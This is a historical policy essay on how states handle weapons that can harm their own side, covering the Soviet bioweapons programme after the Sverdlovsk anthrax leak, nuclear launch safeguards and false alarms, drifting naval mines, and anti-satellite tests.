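Alibek said that if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city, hundreds of thousands could have died. That seems too high for a release of this size. At a ceramics factory less than three kilometres downwind, between 1 and 2 per cent of the workers caught the disease. Even if people across the whole city had caught it at that rate, about 12,000 to 24,000 would have fallen ill. That would still have been a catastrophe, and only the weather kept the number of cases from being closer to it.

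The cover-up hampered the response. According to Dawn, the army did not warn the civilian authorities, and local health officials had to work out what to do themselves. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April. Health teams then burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters about sick animals, but they also gave out antibiotics and vaccinated most of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible.

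### Why did the work go on?

The accident harmed the weapon's owners as well as bystanders, since ten of the people on the compensation list lived in the two military compounds. The Soviet Union kept expanding the programme. A government that strongly feared losing control might have closed it, or at least moved it away from cities and asked whether the weapons were worth having.

Part of the reason may be that Sverdlovsk looked like an industrial accident. The anthrax did not spread from person to person, the outbreak ended on its own, and the cause was a filter that workers could replace. An official could reasonably have concluded that the plant needed better maintenance. The accident showed little about what smallpox would do in a war, which the leadership could only predict.

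A more familiar explanation is that the Soviets believed the Americans were cheating, and the United States gave them some reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they kept sending messages through a double agent, who claimed that the country still had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year.

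The 2012 history suggested that this deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both judgements could be right, since a false report could have led officials to make more anthrax without being the reason they cheated. Leitenberg relies on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception. The papers are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. But Soviet intelligence never found a secret American site, which also counts against the theory that the deception influenced Soviet decisions.

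Still, some insiders sincerely believed that the Americans had a hidden programme. Alibek wrote that he believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. Such a belief explains why someone might want to match the Americans but not why he would think the weapons safe to own, so even on this account the fear of falling behind outweighed any fear of the germs.

Institutional interests explain more. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, to the General Staff directorate responsible for germ weapons, and to officials of the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. The American Joint Chiefs had been half-hearted about germ weapons and had to defend them against the State Department and the president's science advisers. The Soviet officials and scientists who best understood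 the dangers owed their budgets and careers to the work, and nobody with comparable knowledge seems to have had the job of arguing against them.

Secrecy protected this arrangement, but the leaders knew about some of it. Military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. But Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew the country had an illegal offensive programme, which he repeatedly denied to American and British leaders. The Politburo had discussed the programme as early as November 1986, when it considered a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. Destroying them would have made an accident with stored weapons less likely, but it would also have removed the most incriminating evidence. Secrecy may have hidden the work's hazards and scale from the leaders, but it cannot explain why Gorbachev failed to end a programme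 he knew about. Leitenberg points to Gorbachev's political weakness in 1990 and 1991, when he was dealing with food shortages, independence movements and Boris Yeltsin's bid for power.

Soviet planners may also have thought that vaccines and distance would protect their own population, though there is less direct evidence for this. Vaccines offer some protection against known strains, but the programme was trying to create strains that vaccines would not stop. These could have threatened Soviet citizens too unless scientists also developed a new vaccine. Distance would have offered even less protection, because an epidemic among the likely targets would have started close to Soviet territory. The weapons were sprays and bomblets for aircraft that could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets were in Europe and China.

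The reserve plants suggest another reason the planners might have accepted the risk. The plants were to start production when a major war with the United States seemed near. Both sides would expect nuclear attacks in such a war, so the planners might have thought that an epidemic spreading back to the Soviet Union would add only modestly to the losses. If so, they could have recognised that the weapon was uncontrollable and still thought it worth having.

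### Admission, denial and closed laboratories

In 1992 President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged under American pressure that the Soviet programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and in May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but Leitenberg writes that he did neither. That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites to visits, but Russian negotiators obstructed agreement on the details until the talks ended in 1996.

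American and European governments paid to convert the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and in return gained enough access to satisfy themselves about what was going on inside. But the three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and in 2014 Leitenberg thought that nobody outside could tell whether weapons work continued there.

The State Department is more certain. In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, it concludes that Russia has an offensive programme and that the Soviet one was "absorbed, not dismantled". It publicly cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, once a centre for turning viruses into weapons, along with incomplete declarations and a law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme. These are good grounds for suspicion, but a closed and newly renovated laboratory could also be doing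 defensive work. The department may have stronger classified evidence.

Russia makes similar accusations. In June 2026 its Defence Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about military research at American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The convention has no inspection body that could examine either country's accusations.

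The same lack of access makes even a possible accident hard to investigate. A 28-year-old researcher at an anti-plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died in the autumn of 2026, and local media reported that she had caught plague in the laboratory. Russian officials said she had died of pneumonia of unknown cause. *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (Young, 2026) reported that they had initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts and that the World Health Organization wanted to know why. The State Department formally asked Moscow for information (Knox, 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). None of this shows that plague escaped or that the institute was working on weapons, but after Sverdlovsk, foreign governments have reason to want more than an official denial.

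### Relying on a rival to be afraid

The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to give up biological weapons, since it worked on contagious diseases and had lost dozens of people to an accident, yet it continued its programme. A shared danger is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a rival will do. The rival's decision depends heavily on who assesses the danger, what they stand to lose if the work ends, and whether anyone outside the programme can challenge them, and foreign governments can seldom see any of this.

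Misjudging Moscow did not leave the United States defenceless, even though the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, because the United States had given up a weapon it barely wanted and still had its nuclear forces. A government would take a much greater risk if it gave up a weapon that could decide a war because it assumed its rival feared the weapon just as much.

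## How have nuclear states limited the risk of launching by mistake or without authority?

Nuclear weapons could decide a war, but their owners have good reason to fear losing control of them. The United States and the Soviet Union were never willing to give the weapons up, so they looked for ways to make a mistaken or unauthorised launch less likely.

Nuclear states face what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never dilemma". In Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), he explained that a president must always be able to fire, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy that thought it could paralyse the arsenal would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. But the weapons must never go off by accident or without authority, and measures that serve one aim often harm the other. For example, if field commanders may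 fire when they lose contact with Washington, an enemy gains little by destroying Washington, but a confused or disobedient officer could start a nuclear war. Scott Sagan, who has studied nuclear accidents, wrote that the military commands had been asked "to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

A few safety devices reduce the risk of an accident with little loss of readiness. American warheads contain sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the spin and altitude changes of a real attack, so dropping one should not set it off. Most other measures make weapons slower or harder to fire, and commanders have often resisted them for that reason.

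### Locks on the weapons

By the end of the 1950s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with the forces of several NATO allies. Members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 found that little more than an American sentry could stop someone from taking off in an armed allied aircraft without permission. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks, according to a collection of records from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

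The solution was the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation from above. Kennedy's order of June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), came with a memorandum in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out five options for fitting the locks. The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. Kennedy chose the most complete, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units, and cost about $23 million.

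The best lock available was electromechanical and kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. It was hard to fit to some bombs, so technicians would instead put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner expected this equipment to give "probably decisive protection against individual psychotics" and to deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. He was less confident that it would protect against theft, because a group that seized a weapon might be able to bypass the lock.

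Fear of losing control was only part of the motive for the locks. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons, and Washington did not want its allies to become independent nuclear powers. Locking a bomb in West Germany served both purposes even if every German officer could be trusted not to use it without authority. But Kennedy's decision to lock the weapons held by American forces too suggests that he also worried about his own troops, although he may have done so partly because singling out the allies would have been awkward.

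The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. The name "permissive action link" was partly a concession to them, since engineers had first called the device a "prescribed action link", which sounded more restrictive. Wiesner answered the worry about readiness by saying that a headquarters could release the numbers that opened the locks to the American custodians in an emergency, and the weapons would then be as ready as before. This made the locks easier to accept, but it made their protection depend on who held the numbers. *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (U.S. National Security Council, 1963) records that the project had the government's top priority by March 1963.

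The locks reached long-range weapons more slowly. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit them to Minuteman, its main land-based missile, until it had considered a feasibility report (U.S. Department of Defense, 1963, *Permissive link for Minuteman*). The navy kept coded controls off its submarines until the 1990s, arguing that a submarine might lose contact with headquarters just when it needed to fire. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of rapid launch, said that when his missiles got locks, Strategic Air Command set the codes to all zeros. The air force has denied this. Feaver calls the general problem a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give units more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

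### Bombers in the air and messages between capitals

From the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept up to a dozen armed B-52 bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not catch the whole force on the ground. Schelling had argued that such flights could make accidental war less likely even if they caused more crashes.

The armed flights led to crashes. On 17 January 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, in southern Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. There was no nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The US Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule air base in Greenland, also spreading plutonium. Strategic Air Command ended the armed flights within days.

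The Thule crash also exposed a danger that Schelling's argument had left out. The base housed one of the radars used to detect Soviet missiles, and the bomber had been flying nearby partly to check that the radar was still there. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, Washington would have lost contact with the radar, which would have looked like the start of an attack.

By then the United States could stop the flights with little loss to its ability to retaliate, because it had about a thousand Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and a fleet of missile submarines. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already wanted to cut the flights to save money, and the crash probably determined when they ended. Other bombers stayed armed and ready on the runway until 1991.

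Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in June 1963 the superpowers agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. In September 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards, and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report worrying signals on their warning systems and to give notice of test launches of missiles that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country.

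A protocol on emergency messages followed in September 1976. It seems to have stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). None of these agreements required either side to give up a weapon or to trust the other much.

### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea for three days and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across several republics. These tactical weapons worried American officials because they were small, numerous and often stored near troops whose loyalty nobody could predict.

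On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He also took the bombers off alert, along with missiles due for retirement. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Bush did not try to negotiate a treaty because it would have taken years, and he could not be sure a Soviet government would still exist to sign it.

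Bush could spare the weapons because they had lost much of their purpose by then. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, and nuclear artillery in western Germany could hit little except Germany and its newly friendly neighbours. Fear of what was happening in the Soviet Union better explains why he acted so quickly, and why he moved first without inspections or a signed promise in return. He gave up American weapons so that Gorbachev would collect Soviet ones that Moscow might soon lose control of.

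This is also the best nuclear example of a government limiting its own arsenal because a rival might lose control. Moscow brought the tactical weapons in the other republics back to Russia, but it kept many of them. In testimony on the *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026), Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force put Russia's current tactical stockpile at about 2,000 and said that Moscow was modernising it.

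### The minutes from launch to impact

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. American officials often call it "launch under attack", and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs gave the two terms the same definition. The option matters most for missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can find and destroy while their owner waits for proof of an attack.

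A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. American satellites that came into service in the early 1970s could detect the heat of a launch and give 25 to 30 minutes' warning. Radars detected the warheads later, about 15 minutes before impact.

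The response also takes time. A 1975 report for the RAND Corporation, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president decided to fire. A president who waited for the radars would therefore have to decide between the fifteenth minute and roughly the twenty-third. Assessing the data, reaching the president and explaining the options would take up some of those eight minutes. The figures come from different years, so this is only a rough reconstruction, but it is close to the three to seven minutes that Robert Gates, a White House official under President Carter, later gave for the president's decision. Only the president can order a launch, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) described the time pressure as "extraordinarily intense".

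A missile from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, and mistakenly reported a submarine missile launch off Oregon. Odom wrote that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### When the warnings were wrong

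Warning systems gave false alarms from the start. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Four later episodes are better known, partly because the systems had become faster and more closely connected to the nuclear forces.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | A test scenario entered the live American warning display | Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off; officers found the error within six minutes |
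| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Varying numbers of Soviet missiles, such as 2 and then 200 | A suspected faulty chip and poor message design | Bomber crews started their engines; other sensors showed no attack |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds towards a Soviet satellite | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible submarine missile near Norway | A Norwegian research rocket | Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, then saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia |

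The alarm of November 1979 began at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists explained that it looked to the operators like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright, 2015). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, and officers at other command posts noticed the mismatch within a minute.

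Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its own errors before they could become dangerous. His memorandum, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), also said that nobody had put nuclear forces on higher alert, but Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert" (Kimball, 2019). Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within days of the false alarm and had access to the records, so his version is probably more reliable on this point.

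Brown was too optimistic when he wrote that a new rule on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Seven months later, NORAD produced more false alarms because of a different fault, which engineers traced to a 46-cent chip. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown then told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. He warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another alarm, and put his confidence in the people who read the data.

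According to Gates, one of these alarms led Odom to wake Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive at first dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because the June fault put twos in place of zeros, which could easily have produced 2,200.

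The November error also alarmed the Soviet leadership, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the draft insulting and complained of "complacency" about false alerts. The two governments quarrelled over the error even though they had a clear common interest in preventing such errors.

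In September 1983 the Soviet system relied more heavily on one man. Petrov was on duty at a satellite control centre near Moscow when the system warned of five incoming American missiles, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles, so he had to judge the warning before they could confirm or refute it.

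Norway had given advance notice of the rocket launch that set off the 1995 alarm, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews. It is unclear how close the episode came to disaster. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms, and some specialists think later accounts exaggerated the danger. A Hudson Institute paper on decision time notes more generally that past false alarms are not always easy to interpret.

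Defenders of the system can say that people caught every error, but Sagan argues that the alarms might have ended differently during a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. Such tests were common. On 14 March 1980, less than three months before the June alarms, American officers called an emergency conference because the possible path of one Soviet test missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles landed in Kamchatka.

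Even a small risk from each false alarm adds up over time. Suppose that there is one serious false alarm every decade and that each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one of the five alarms causes a launch is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. With two alarms a decade, it rises to almost 10 per cent.

Nobody knows how likely a false alarm is to cause a launch, and the safe record so far is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if each alarm had a 10 per cent chance of causing a launch, there would be a 59 per cent chance of five alarms passing safely. The risk surely also varies with circumstances, because the same signal would be more believable during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime. We would therefore learn little from more peacetime false alarms about how people would behave in a crisis.

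### Why governments kept the option

American officials knew the dangers of launching on warning before it was practical. A National Security Council study from around 1960 noted that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, and judged it essential to avoid firing missiles on a false warning. McNamara reportedly told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived an attack. But by the late 1970s the American war plan included an option to launch under attack.

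The military case for being able to launch missiles before an attack lands starts with deterrence. The Soviet Union would gain little from attacking silos it expected to find empty. Brown made this argument in 1970 and supported the option when he became defense secretary. Commanders also wanted to hit Soviet command posts, airfields and missiles before the enemy could make full use of them. Another argument is that taking missiles off alert could be dangerous in a crisis, because each side might race to put them back on alert and give the other a reason to strike first.

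Odom, who worked in the White House, disagreed with Brown. In 1979 he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that a quick reply would hit "empty Soviet silos". The explosions from that reply could also destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. He advised cancelling the option, and his superiors ignored him. Other critics point out that submarines at sea can survive an attack and retaliate later, so a president need not fire land-based missiles to prevent a Soviet victory. This argument is strong as long as submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. It is weaker against commanders who want to destroy enemy forces quickly, since retaliating later would not meet that goal.

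US presidents kept the option of launching on warning of an attack but said they did not depend on it. In 1981 President Reagan directed planners not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but to leave the Soviet Union unsure of what the United States would do. In 1997 President Clinton also directed the military not to rely on it and to keep forces that could retaliate after absorbing an attack, though planners could still offer a president a rapid launch.

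Barack Obama promised during his campaign to work with Russia to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert". In his 2013 guidance, he concluded that a surprise disarming attack had become much less likely and directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while "retaining the ability" to do it. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* criticized even this reduction as part of an unwise weakening of the deterrent. The military also kept aiming its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. That would help if one were fired by mistake, but not if a president ordered an attack because of a false alarm, since crews would then load the real targets.

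### A machine for waiting

The Soviet Union tried another way to reduce the pressure to decide quickly. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could order retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. In the usual account, the system would check for signs of an attack, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to missiles across the country.

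Perimeter resembled Kahn's doomsday machine, but it still relied on people and used the existing nuclear arsenal. Blair was uneasy that it gave a few officers so much power and left so much of the work to machines. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, thought it made war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of firing at once for fear of losing the power to reply.

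The system's secrecy gives this argument some support. A system that American leaders did not know about could do little to deter them, but it could still calm leaders in Moscow. Soviet officials kept most military projects secret, though, so the secrecy is only modest evidence of what they intended. The argument also depends on Perimeter not triggering a launch during an accident or a communications failure, which outsiders cannot check. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

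### Alert postures in 2026

The United States still keeps its land-based missiles ready for rapid launch. In April 2026, Gebara called them the "most responsive" part of the nuclear force, and their replacement, Sentinel, will also be based in silos. The Pentagon is revising its nuclear guidance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), drawing partly on NBC News, reported that officials plan to put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces and more on limited strikes with tactical weapons. If they follow through, the United States will have fewer targets to hit within minutes, which could weaken one reason for rapid launch. But the reported plans do not include taking missiles off alert, and a greater readiness to use small nuclear weapons creates other dangers.

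Russia's published doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, also allows nuclear use after reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. Both Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor before authorising retaliation, according to Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). This guards against a fault like the one in 1983, provided there is time to wait for radar confirmation.

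The biggest change is in China, which for decades kept a small force at low readiness and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has about 600 warheads. It has also built three silo fields with room for up to 320 missiles. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025) concludes that China is probably making progress towards "early warning counterstrike", which is similar to launch on warning.

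Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then check the alert. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, as they would need to in such a counterstrike. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Korda's team could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence.

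Gebara went further and spoke of a "policy shift". Oliwier Gorgoń, an analyst at Defence24, also sees a change of doctrine, and he considers the sensors and command chain better evidence of it than the growing number of warheads (Gorgoń, 2026, *Launch on warning*). China has built much of what launch on warning requires. It is harder to establish whether its leaders intend to fire on a warning alone, because nearly all the public evidence concerns equipment and exercises, and much of it comes from a rival government. According to The Edge Singapore, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not comment on the details of the Pentagon's findings when asked about them, and accused Washington of seeking a "pretext" to upgrade its own forces.

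China's move makes sense as a response to the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma. Its silos are vulnerable to American missiles, and being able to launch before they are hit makes an attack less attractive. But it will also expose Chinese leaders to false alarms like those Brzezinski and Petrov faced, which they have less experience of handling. China gave the United States notice of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, but the Pentagon says China has shown no interest in a standing agreement to notify launches. Moscow and Washington have had one in some form since 1971. The 1971 agreement has no expiry date, so it remained in force when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

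### Buying control without giving up the weapon

The United States spent heavily on warning and communications but, contrary to Kahn's advice, gave up little capability that it still wanted. The locks on its weapons in Europe cost $23 million and left the weapons usable. It ended airborne alert once other forces could survive an attack, and brought its tactical weapons home after its main enemy had begun to collapse. When control would have meant giving up rapid launch, successive presidents chose better sensors, more careful procedures and promises not to rely on rapid launch.

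Nuclear states were willing to act alone when a rival would gain nothing from it. Kennedy had reason to put locks on American weapons whether or not the Soviets locked theirs, because a deranged American officer was just as dangerous either way. Taking missiles off alert alone might have left a state open to attack, and Russia never agreed to do it jointly. When states' fear of losing control conflicted with their fear of a surprise attack, they usually acted on the fear of attack.

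Feaver thinks systems that give a president more time are among the wisest things a government can buy, and he warns against removing people from the launch decision. The United States and China have since endorsed human control of that decision in a pledge that also covers AI. Paul Davis, in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), urged the United States to emphasise assuring control and avoiding accidents more in its modernisation. These investments are sensible, but they can also make rapid launch easier to justify. After the false alarm of 1979, Brown took the officers' success in catching the error as evidence that the system was fundamentally sound, and the missiles stayed on alert.

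## Which other technologies have been limited because they could harm their users?

Nuclear missiles are a hard test of whether fear of losing control leads states to limit a technology, because few governments that own them think they can do without them. States had less to lose by limiting drifting mines, explosions in orbit, a nuclear-powered missile, self-spreading malware and mirror-image bacteria, all of which can also injure the side that uses them.

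### Mines that drift

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. Most float on an anchored cable, but a storm can break the cable, and some navies dropped mines with no anchor. Once the ship that laid a drifting mine has gone, nobody can steer the mine or switch it off.

Russia and Japan both used contact mines in their war of 1904–05, and Russia's own mines were among the first to sink Russian ships. In the first week of the war, the minelayer Yenisei struck a mine from the field it was laying outside the port of Dalny. The cruiser Boyarin went to investigate, hit another mine and was also lost. Mines continued to sink neutral ships after the war ended. At the Hague conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people on fishing boats and coastal trading vessels, although China had not fought in the war.

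Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines and keep anchored ones close to shore. It had the world's largest navy and merchant fleet, so it had the most ships to lose and the least need for a cheap weapon. Germany, with a smaller fleet, wanted to keep a weapon that could hold a stronger navy at a distance. The compromise was the Eighth Hague Convention of October 1907, whose preamble states that it was then "impossible to forbid" contact mines.

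Article I, in the text published by the State Department, required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. An hour was long enough for a fleeing ship to drop mines in front of its pursuers, but it limited how far the mines could drift into a shipping lane or back towards the ship's own fleet. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed. This is close to a model response to loss of control, because the rule allows the weapon to stay armed while someone is in charge of it and requires it to disarm afterwards.

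The rest of the convention was much weaker. Article II banned laying mines off enemy coasts with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a commander who could name any other purpose was free to lay them. France and Germany refused to accept even that. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", but the convention set no deadline. It also did not ban laying anchored mines on the high seas. Article VII weakened the convention most, because it made the rules apply only if every state in the war had joined.

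*Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) does not list Russia as a signatory, although Russia took part in the conference. The convention therefore did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. Germany was laying mines off the Suffolk coast by 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the war. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area that November and later mined large parts of it. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 anchored mines between Scotland and Norway. Neutral ships hit mines throughout the war.

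The engineering rule held up better than the promises about where to lay mines. The American mines of 1918 had a switch meant to disarm them if they broke loose and floated up. A navy had its own reasons for wanting this, because its ships would have to sail through the same water and clear it afterwards. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has still influenced customary law.

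The fear of losing control explains Article I fairly well, but a neutral shipowner would have asked for the same device. The preamble refers to protecting "peaceful navigation", which suggests that the delegates were thinking at least as much about other people's ships as about their own. Land mines do not drift back to the side that laid them, and the later campaign against them was based mainly on the suffering of civilians.

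### Explosions in orbit

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, was partly meant to find out whether extra radiation in the belts around the earth could disable enemy missiles. The test disabled six satellites, four of them American, one British and one Soviet. Telstar 1, which relayed the first live television between North America and Europe, went into orbit the day after the explosion but failed within months because the radiation had persisted. Both superpowers were also planning to send people through those belts to the moon.

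Neither country stopped at once, and both exploded more weapons at high altitude that autumn. But in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. Governments that feared losing control of their tests would have set about the same limits.

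They also had other reasons to draw the line there. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, amid public alarm about fallout, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had made both leaders more eager for an agreement. A ban on underground tests was the hardest to verify, and the weapons laboratories wanted to continue those tests. Byers and Boley, who study space policy at the University of British Columbia, write that Starfish Prime prompted the superpowers to negotiate the treaty. This probably overstates the test's role, but the test did give three governments a selfish reason to include space.

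In *The Politics of Space Security*, the political scientist James Clay Moltz argues that the superpowers gradually learned that a dozen nuclear explosions, or enough fast-moving debris, could make low orbits useless to everyone indefinitely. They accepted limits on weapons in space so that they could safely use it for spy satellites, early warning and weather forecasting. Neither had to trust the other or care about bystanders. Moltz does not think this outcome was inevitable, since a breakdown in communication or a bid for advantage could have led to confrontation instead.

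Debris later replaced radiation as the main worry. A missile that hits a satellite can produce tens of thousands of fragments, and at orbital speed a piece three to five millimetres across can disable another satellite. Each collision makes more fragments and so more collisions, a process Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described in 1978. In 1985 the US Air Force shot down a satellite over the objections of NASA scientists and left 285 trackable pieces in orbit. The Pentagon then cancelled further tests and adopted its first debris guidelines within a year, though Congress had also voted to stop the tests.

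China and Russia had similar reasons for caution but destroyed satellites anyway. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old satellites at an altitude of about 850 kilometres. The impact left more than 3,500 trackable pieces, some of which will stay in orbit for centuries. In November 2021 Russia destroyed a Soviet-era satellite at about 480 kilometres. The debris crossed the altitudes of at least 50 working Russian satellites, half of which belonged to the defence ministry. It also endangered the International Space Station, which had two Russian cosmonauts on board.

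Even officials who understood the danger did not always rule these weapons out. Moltz quotes Gary Payton, an Air Force official, as saying in 2006, "We'd be fools to actually get into the kinetic energy anti-satellite business." Two years later the US Navy shot down a failing American spy satellite, saying that its toxic fuel might reach the ground. Debris falls back sooner from low orbits, so the navy struck the satellite at about 240 kilometres, and India chose a target at about 283 kilometres for its 2019 test. Choosing such low altitudes suggests concern about control, but some fragments still flew much higher.

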